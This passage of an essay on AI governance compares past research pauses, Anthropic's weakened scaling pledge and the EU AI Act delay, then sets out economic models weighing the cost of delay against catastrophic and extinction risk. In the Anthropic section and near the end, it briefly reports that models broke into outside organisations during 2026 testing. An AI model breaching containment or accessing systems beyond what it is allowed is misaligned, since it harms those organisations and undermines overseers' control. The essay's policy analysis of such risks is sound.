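In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped about 20 projects at first, though the NIH later let around half of them continue. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for each risky proposal. Reviewers would ask whether the benefits justified the risk, whether a safer method existed and whether the laboratory could do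 the work safely.

By 2017, there was no new protection against an escaped virus. The government had better procedures for choosing projects, which could reduce the number of dangerous experiments but not contain an outbreak. The department reviewed proposals in private and considered only a handful in the first few years, so outsiders could not tell whether risky work was rare or the definition of it was too narrow.

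The government tightened the rules again after the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people believe began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the pandemic's origin. Officials published a broader policy in May 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a replacement policy was ready. He also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight.

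Trump gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. *Nature* reported that the NIH had meanwhile suspended dozens of projects, including research on tuberculosis. A pause can be reasonable when the existing reviews are poor, but this one began under political pressure, with no new finding about the risk, and scientists had no clear test they could meet to end it. Their position was much like that of the biologists of 1977, who had to follow rules that nobody could change.

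### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

No new protection justified this change. Within months Anthropic said it could not yet make its most capable model safe for general release, and during the spring its models broke into outside organisations. The change was a response to competition, much like the escape clauses Karnofsky had discussed.

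Anthropic's reasoning is still fairly strong, because the race argument applies to a company that pauses alone as well as to a country. Its new policy also replaced the pledge with regular risk reports and published safety plans. Keeping the reporting was useful, because METR used one of the reports to argue that Anthropic had probably crossed its own warning threshold.

But a company that is level with its rivals now has no commitment to stop. In November Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway. Its willingness is encouraging, but outsiders could not have predicted the delay from a rule or insisted on it. A better pledge would specify the size of a "significant" lead, let an outsider measure it, and restore the full promise if the main competitors accept the same terms.

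### The European Union's delay

The EU's AI Act sets special rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets a loan. Companies must manage the risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the systems. Most of these rules were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later.

A law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *The National Law Review* reported that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the main deadline, and moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies get 16 more months for the first group and 12 for the second. The law also tightened other rules by banning AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

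Companies had lobbied for a delay, and many politicians worried that Europe was falling behind. There was also a practical problem, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late and some countries had not yet chosen their regulators. Enforcing the duties on time would have meant punishing companies for failing to meet unfinished standards.

The European Commission first proposed a proper trigger, under which the duties would start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on a final date if they still were not. The EU's legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But the standards could be late again, and companies would then have the same argument for another delay. The EU could reduce this risk by publishing progress on the standards every few months and writing simple temporary requirements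 now, to apply in December 2027 if the full ones are not ready.

| Case | Had a protection arrived? | What pressure was there? | What would bring the control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1979 to 1982 | No, but evidence suggested that most of the work needed none | Scientists wanted to work faster | A proposal through the public revision procedure |
| Gain-of-function research, 2017 | Only a better review of proposals | Researchers wanted funding to resume | No stated event; political pressure did so in 2025 |
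| Anthropic's pledge, 2026 | No | Competition | A significant lead over competitors |
| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | No, and the compliance standards were late | Business lobbying and fear of falling behind | Fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 |

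## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of harm

Pressure to loosen controls is sometimes reasonable, because delay also does harm. A regulator needs a way to decide whether another month of restriction is worth it.

### A rule for each month

A regulator could keep access restricted while:

(1 − s) × h × L > b

Weighing delay against harm means comparing the expected loss that another month of restriction would prevent with what the public gives up in return.

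| Term | Meaning | Who could estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Benefit the public loses each month because of the restriction | Economists, from sales and trials with customers | Companies have reason to exaggerate it |
| h | Monthly chance that open access causes a catastrophe | Model testers, security agencies and forecasters | There is no record of similar catastrophes |
| L | Loss if the catastrophe happens | Insurers, economists and public health experts | Somebody has to put a value on lives |
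| s | Share of the risk that rivals or copies would create anyway | Intelligence agencies and groups that track open models | Rivals hide their progress |

If a company already sells a restricted version of a model, b includes only the extra value of opening it fully. Stolen copies count towards s, so poor security weakens the case for restriction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting access costs the public $2 billion a month, and that open access would carry a 0.5% monthly chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $5 billion a month. If rivals would create none of that risk, restriction is worthwhile. If they would create 60% of it anyway, restriction prevents only $2 billion of expected loss and breaks even, and above 60% it costs more than it saves.

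The answer depends heavily on h:

| Monthly chance of catastrophe | Expected monthly loss | When restriction pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.5 billion | Never |
| 0.5% | $5 billion | When s is below 0.6 |
| 5% | $50 billion | When s is below 0.96 |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about an event that has never happened. A regulator who thinks these three estimates are equally likely should use their average, 1.85%, instead of the middle one. The expected loss is then $18.5 billion a month, nearly all of it from the highest estimate. Anyone who persuades the regulator to take an alarming estimate seriously can therefore prolong the restriction, so forecasters should have to publish their reasoning and past accuracy.

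If rivals add nothing to the risk, tests that showed which estimate is right would be worth about $500 million a month on average. There is a one-in-three chance that the lowest estimate is right, in which case opening access would gain the public $1.5 billion a month after allowing for the risk.

The regulator should also recalculate regularly, because s rises as rivals catch up. The time open-weight models take to match the frontier is a rough guide to when this will happen.

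### The value of waiting

The rule covers one month at a time, so it leaves out what a regulator might learn by waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why this matters, using the example of developing a natural area. A developer can't restore the wilderness after building on it, but can still build later after waiting. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people will know more about the costs and benefits later, a planner should build less now than today's best estimates suggest, even if the planner is not averse to risk. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open *quasi-option value*.

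Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. There is a 90% chance that this is harmless and brings $50 billion in benefits, and a 10% chance that it causes a net loss of $200 billion. Publishing now is worth $25 billion on average:

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25

But suppose a year of research would reveal whether the model is harmful, and waiting would reduce the benefits of a harmless one to $45 billion. The developer would publish only if the model proved harmless, so waiting is worth $40.5 billion on average, $15.5 billion more than publishing now.

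This advantage depends on the research producing results and on publication being irreversible. If researchers learned nothing during the year, the developer would lose some of the benefits and still face the same risk. If the developer could withdraw a harmful model after only $5 billion of damage, publishing now would be worth $44.5 billion, more than waiting. A hold is therefore most useful when it comes with a funded research plan and the next step is hard to undo.

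### Adopting the technology gradually

A regulator can allow a technology in some industries and ban it in others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may have many harmful uses, and some industries that have switched may be unable to go back. The damage grows as the technology becomes more capable.

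In their model, an industry should switch when:

immediate gain > μ × λ × η × loss

μ is the current belief that the technology will prove harmful, λ is the rate at which the harm would appear if so, and η is the chance that the industry would be unable to switch back. The formula has the same form as the monthly rule. In the main example, μ starts at 20%, the harm would take 20 years to appear on average (so λ is 5% a year), and half the industries would be unable to switch back. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 0.5% a year.

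As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there will not be one. After 20 uneventful years, the estimated probability of a disaster (μ) would fall from 20% to about 8%. Industries with the least potential for harm should switch to the new technology first, and adoption should usually speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%.

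Surprisingly, it takes almost 60 years if growth rises to 3.8%. A faster-growing technology can do more damage before anyone discovers the harm, and its long-term benefits are so large that a short delay loses only a small part of them. This result depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth generally favours faster adoption.

These dates are poor forecasts for AI. The example assumes that the old and new technologies start out equally productive, so waiting sacrifices no output at first. In the slower-growth case, the new technology is only about 6% more productive after ten years. AI already does some work much faster than people, so early delay would sacrifice more output than in the model. The recommendation to begin with the least dangerous industries is more useful than the dates.

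### Learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans objected to another part of the model. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans assumes that people discover the harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

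His model has two periods. Suppose the technology brings $2 billion of benefits in each period but also causes $10 billion of damage if it is harmful. If there is a 25% chance that it is harmful, using it for one period loses $500 million on average. But full use would also reveal whether it is harmful. There is a 75% chance that it is harmless and can bring another $2 billion in the second period, which adds $1.5 billion on average. Full use in the first period is therefore worth $1 billion overall, provided the regulator can end it if the technology proves harmful.

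Applying his model to these invented figures, and valuing both periods equally, gives:

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best initial use if reversible | Best initial use if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 15% | Full | About 70% |
| 25% | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None |

Whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are closer to the truth depends on the type of harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. Society can survive a bad trial in these areas and change the rules. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, the first clear evidence from real use might be the pandemic itself, so laboratory tests are a safer way to learn.

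Learning from use also requires somebody to look for the harm. A guest article in Business & Finance describes two inventions by Thomas Midgley, leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Leaded petrol poisoned people and Freon damaged the ozone layer, but both were sold for decades before governments banned them. A regulator that allows early use should therefore collect data from the start and keep the power to withdraw permission.

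### Growth against extinction

The monthly rule works badly when L is human extinction. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it justifies permanent restriction. If a regulator puts a dollar value on it instead, the answer depends mostly on how that value was chosen.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, instead compared the value of being richer with the value of being alive. In his simplest model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. The planner should continue while:

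growth rate > yearly chance of extinction × v

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and v starts at six. The right side is then 6%, so the planner continues. But as people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive, so v rises.

When the planner stops depends heavily on how quickly v rises. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, v reaches ten after 40 years, and the planner stops then, having accepted a 33% chance of extinction. Under another common assumption, in which extra income loses its value faster, the planner stops after about four and a half years and accepts a risk of about 4%. Economists cannot settle which assumption is right by studying AI, because the answer depends on people's preferences.

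The model also assumes that the yearly risk cannot be reduced. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, explored what happens if society can make AI safer during a pause. Houlden later found an error in the code and reported in August 2025 that pauses were optimal in some cases the original results had missed.

### Lives lost while waiting

Earlier use may save lives, and the rule should count them in b. US government agencies often value a life saved at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, saving 300 lives a month would add $3 billion to b in the hypothetical example, making the benefit of opening access equal to the expected loss.

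About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Preventing just one in 17,000 of those deaths would save about 300 lives a month, so a technology that improved medicine even slightly could justify considerable risk. But the regulator should count only the lives that restricted access would fail to save. If approved researchers can already use the model to find a drug, publishing its weights may save few extra lives.

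Bostrom takes this argument much further. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, but that successful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could extend this to 1,400. That is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone were below about 97%:

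(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. The argument therefore depends greatly on medicine that does not exist yet.

Waiting is often better than launching immediately, because safety research can reduce the risk. Bostrom calculated the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk |
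|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Slow progress makes waiting pointless in this model, because people die while the risk hardly changes. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

Bostrom chose to count only people alive today in these results, and he warns that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. In a 2003 paper that counted future generations, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, called the case for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances.

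### Why the models disagree

| Model | Advice | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow and Fisher | Delay a step that nobody can undo | Waiting brings new information |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adopt gradually, starting where the potential harm is smallest | Society learns as time passes, even without use |
| Gans | Adopt sooner if use is reversible | Society learns only from use |
| Jones | Accept anything from a small risk to a large one | How quickly extra wealth loses its value |
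| Bostrom | Develop quickly, then pause briefly before full use | Only people alive today count, and success greatly extends their lives |

Some of these disagreements are about facts that a regulator can find out, such as whether laboratory tests predict the harms that appear in use and whether customers can stop using a product. Experiments cannot settle how much future generations matter. Elected politicians should decide that openly, because otherwise the choice will be hidden in an official's estimate of L.

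### Who gains and who pays

The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who gain may not be the people who are harmed. Suppose a company would receive half of the $2 billion monthly benefit and, because it would go bankrupt, bear only a tenth of the $1 trillion loss. Opening access would earn it $1 billion a month at an expected cost of $500 million. The company would open access even though the public would be worse off.

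One of Acemoglu and Lensman's remedies is a tax equal to the expected harm that a company ignores, which would be $4.5 billion a month in this example. They warn that a single tax rate for every industry would slow adoption but could not change which industries adopt first. For instance, social media companies might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and adopt it before industries where it would do less harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-harm industries use the technology freely while high-harm ones wait.

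Timing also affects people differently. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. People in other countries may bear the risk without any say. A regulator should therefore publish who benefits and who bears the risk, as well as the totals. It could also reduce the conflict by giving patients and poorer countries early access to the safer uses.

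### What each protection changes

Regulators should apply the rule separately to laboratory research and to wider release, because protections affect them differently. In Phase 1, the dangerous capability does not exist, so h is zero and the monthly rule does not justify any restrictions. Cheap preparations can still be worthwhile because they keep later choices open.

Good laboratory containment brings h close to zero for research, so more people can experiment in Phase 3. For wider release, other protections matter more:

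| Protection | Effect on the rule | Effect on the case for restricting release |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratories and hosted access | Lower b, because people get more benefits without full release | Stronger |
| Better security and agreements with rivals | Lower s | Stronger |
| Faster software repairs and DNA screening | Lower h | Weaker |
| Vaccines, backups and emergency plans | Lower L | Weaker |

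Suppose hosted access provides three-quarters of the benefits the public was missing, so b falls from $2 billion to $500 million. If h and L are unchanged, restricting full release would then be worthwhile until s reached 0.9.

If outside protection halves both h and L, the expected loss falls from $5 billion to $1.25 billion a month. If rivals add nothing, this lower loss would justify full release when b is $2 billion, but not when hosted access has reduced b to $500 million. Good restricted access therefore makes Phase 4 less urgent, and the regulator can reasonably ask for stronger outside protection before starting it.

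### Why a short hold at the end can be worth more

The monthly rule suits a hosted model, which the company can withdraw. Publishing weights is irreversible, so it makes more sense to estimate the total chance that publication leads to catastrophe. If we call that chance p, and ignore rivals, another month of waiting is worthwhile while:

monthly fall in p × L > b

With L still at $1 trillion and b at $2 billion, suppose p starts at 5% and research reduces it by a tenth of its current value each month. The first month lowers p by half a percentage point, which is worth $5 billion. The hold should last about nine months, by which time p is about 1.9% and another month would be worth slightly less than it costs. If research reduced p by only a hundredth of its value each month, the first month would be worth $500 million, less than the $2 billion it costs. The regulator would then have to choose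 between releasing the model and refusing permission indefinitely.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs safety progress against the other dangers people face while they wait. Binder found that a deployment risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch sooner rather than more safely.

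Research probably reduces the risk fastest once the dangerous system exists, because scientists can then test it instead of theorizing about it. In one of his scenarios, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year before the system exists and at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months afterwards. At those rates, the four months of work would cut the risk by about 30%, which would take nearly three and a half years to achieve beforehand.

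Testing can also help regulators choose a better length for the hold. In the same scenario, the best fixed hold would be 18 months, with an average risk of 15.1% at launch. If regulators could respond to test results, the average hold would rise to about three years and the risk would fall to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortened the average hold from 6.3 years to 4.2, though the average risk rose slightly. These results are another reason to tie release to conditions instead of a date.

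An early pause can make a later one harder to impose. Bostrom warns that people may decide the early pause was pointless and refuse another when it would do more good. If chips and training methods keep improving during the pause, developers may also make a sudden leap when it ends.

A late hold works only if the regulator can impose it in time and laboratories can contain the system while scientists study it. The breaches of 2026 happened during testing. If containment is that poor, the regulator should hold development earlier and use the time to build better laboratories. A late hold also requires the leading developer to be far enough ahead to stop without being overtaken, or its rivals to stop too.
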